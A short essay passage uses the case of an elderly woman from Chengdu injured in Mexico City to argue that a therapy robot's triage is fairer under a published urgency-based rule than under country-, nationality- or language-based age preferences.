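Suppose a 75-year-old woman from Chengdu breaks her hip on holiday in Mexico City, and a therapy robot has to decide whether to treat her or a younger patient first. In the benchmark, China has one of the weaker preferences for the young and Mexico has one of the stronger ones. If the robot follows the average preference of the country it is in, she is more likely to wait in Mexico City than she would be in Chengdu with the same injury.

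The robot could use her nationality instead, but it might then treat her differently from a Mexican woman of the same age with the same injury in the next bed. It would also have to decide which country's average to use when the younger patient is Mexican. Language is no better, because her priority could change when a nurse switched the robot from Spanish to Chinese to talk to her.

Visitors have to accept many local rules they had no part in making, such as which side of the road to drive on. A published triage rule can be one of them. If the hospital treats the patient with the more urgent injury first, the woman from Chengdu can ask what the rule is, and it gives her the same place in line as a local patient with an equally urgent injury.
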